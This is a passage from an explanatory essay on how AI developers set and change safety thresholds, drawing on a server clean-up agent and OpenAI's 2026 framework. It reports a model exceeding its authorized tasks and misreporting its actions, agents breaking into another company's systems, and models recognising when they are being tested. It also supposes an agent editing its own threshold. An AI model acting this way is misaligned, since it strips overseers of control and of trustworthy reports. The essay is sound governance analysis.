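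After a change like this, a company can keep the same definition of adequate safeguards and test every model against it, but it is no longer committed to stopping when a model fails. Similarly, the agent on the server could keep its threshold of 0.90 but be allowed to run the best command even when none passes. Comparing only the thresholds before and after would not reveal the change.

The cost formula can justify removing a pause only if pausing would do more harm than carrying on. A company that bases this argument on competition from its rivals relies on the three premises above, and should be able to give its estimates for each.

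### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI kept to its standard and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because of results from internal tests (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back, and in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" in these respects.

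According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model had also become less prone to "laziness", or slackening when a task became difficult. OpenAI had to weigh this improvement against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. If the company had added up the model's scores, the improvement might have made up for the failures, but a separate minimum for each quality, as in Simon's rule, would have prevented this.

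On 18 November, OpenAI still cited GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model that it was holding back to meet its safety standards.

The decision shows that a company can miss a planned release rather than lower its standard, but this was easier because OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra, which customers could use instead of the new model. Under the cost formula, a good fallback like this justifies a high threshold.

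Competitive pressure may also have been unusually low. OpenAI was under scrutiny after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. Rai notes that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had both called for slower AI development that month. Holding back a model just as a rival released a better one would be stronger evidence that the standard can withstand competition.

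Neither news report gives a figure for the threshold the model missed, but Rai reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor. If OpenAI requires a new model to be no worse than the last one, accepting one flawed model would lower the standard for the next.

### Setting the cutoff in advance

An administrator who badly needs space, and who knows that the best command scored 0.71, can easily find reasons for a threshold of 0.70. She is less likely to do so if she has to choose the threshold before she sees any candidates.

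She can still plan for emergencies by setting a separate threshold for each fallback in advance, such as a lower one for when the disk is about to fill. At 3 a.m. the agent only has to determine which case applies. It shouldn't decide this from its own unsupported prediction, because predicting an emergency would give it more freedom. A measurement of how fast the disk is filling would be harder to dispute.

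OpenAI's framework sets some cutoffs in advance. Its automated tests have "indicative thresholds" that suggest when a model has reached a dangerous level of capability, although the Safety Advisory Group can also consider other evidence. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes OpenAI's September 2026 training guidelines, under which developers would track whether models recognise that they are being tested and set specific thresholds for blocking.

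The framework left the safeguards for Critical models until later, and OpenAI expected to update the document before any of its models reached that level. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that in August 2026 the company was rewriting the framework as its models approached or crossed the thresholds. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classified GPT-6 Astra as the company's first Critical model in cybersecurity.

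The people rewriting the framework therefore probably knew which model the new requirements would apply to first. This doesn't seem to have made OpenAI more lenient at the time. The safeguards it announced in August were tougher than before, and many Astra workloads had to wait until they met them. But if OpenAI had written the requirements in 2025, outsiders could have checked the model against a standard that predated it.

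### Who sets the cutoff

The cost formula shows why it matters who sets the threshold. Someone who benefits when actions pass but loses nothing when they go wrong has L = 0, so with F = 0 they prefer a threshold of 0. Someone who is blamed for every accident but gets no credit for good results has G = 0 and prefers a threshold of 1. Moving the decision from a sales team to a safety team could therefore replace a threshold that is too low with one that is too high. Whoever sets the threshold should be accountable for both false acceptances and false rejections.

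Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI's chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision on each release. That person also appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group and can decide without the group's participation. The board is the main internal check. It can reverse decisions, and its Safety and Security Committee can review them and require reports from the leadership. The framework separates advising from deciding, but the executive who decides also answers for the company's commercial results.

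The server's administrator shouldn't set the threshold for deleting other people's files by herself, because she gains the space. The owners should have a say. The agent shouldn't be allowed to edit its own threshold either, or the estimates of L and F used to set it, because if its training rewarded it for completing tasks, it may have learned to favour whatever lets it finish.

### Recording changes

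The 2025 framework includes a log of twelve changes from the previous version. For example, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a risk category under the framework and gave safety drills a lower priority. In the log, OpenAI describes the clause on rivals as a clarification of its focus on marginal risk. The log gives no estimate of how much OpenAI expected the changes to raise or lower risk.

A record based on the cost formula would be easier to check. For the server, it might read:

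> From 3 March, the threshold for deletions is 0.80 instead of 0.90. The server now takes a snapshot every hour, which reduces the estimated loss per wrong deletion from 9 to 4. If the snapshots stop, the threshold returns to 0.90. The file owners approved this change.

If an hourly snapshot later fails to restore a deleted directory, anyone reading the record can see that the reason for the lower threshold no longer holds. They couldn't check this if the record said only "threshold adjusted to improve performance." The condition for returning to 0.90 also matters because a temporary exception can easily become permanent if nobody has to renew it.

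### Common standards

A company that records its changes carefully can still face a rival that accepts more risk, a problem that common standards address. In the invented figures above, the competitive argument works only if the rival's product does more harm than the careful company's would with a lowered threshold. If a common minimum standard kept every company's loss at or below 175 per 1,000 tasks, the careful company could not reduce the total loss by lowering its threshold to that level, however many users left.

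According to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, OpenAI argued in September 2026 that international standards would help to solve collective action problems, in which each party's sensible choice leaves everyone worse off. The company proposed agreed baselines for the rigour of technical safeguards.

Some shared requirements already exist. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company's practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and a code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote a sample policy, the *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), based mainly on the European code. The policy is in the public domain, so any developer can copy it.

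However, two companies could adopt the same wording and still set very different thresholds, because METR's sample contains placeholder sections for them to fill in. A minimum standard can also lead the strictest companies to relax their limits, since they may see no reason to exceed it. Companies in the agreement would still face competition from less careful companies outside it and from models that anyone can download and run without safeguards.

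A numerical limit would be harder to interpret loosely, but companies would also have to agree on how to measure it. A 5% error rate means different things at two companies if only one of them counts deleting an unused home directory as an error, or if one tests its agents on routine clean-ups and the other on shared research data.
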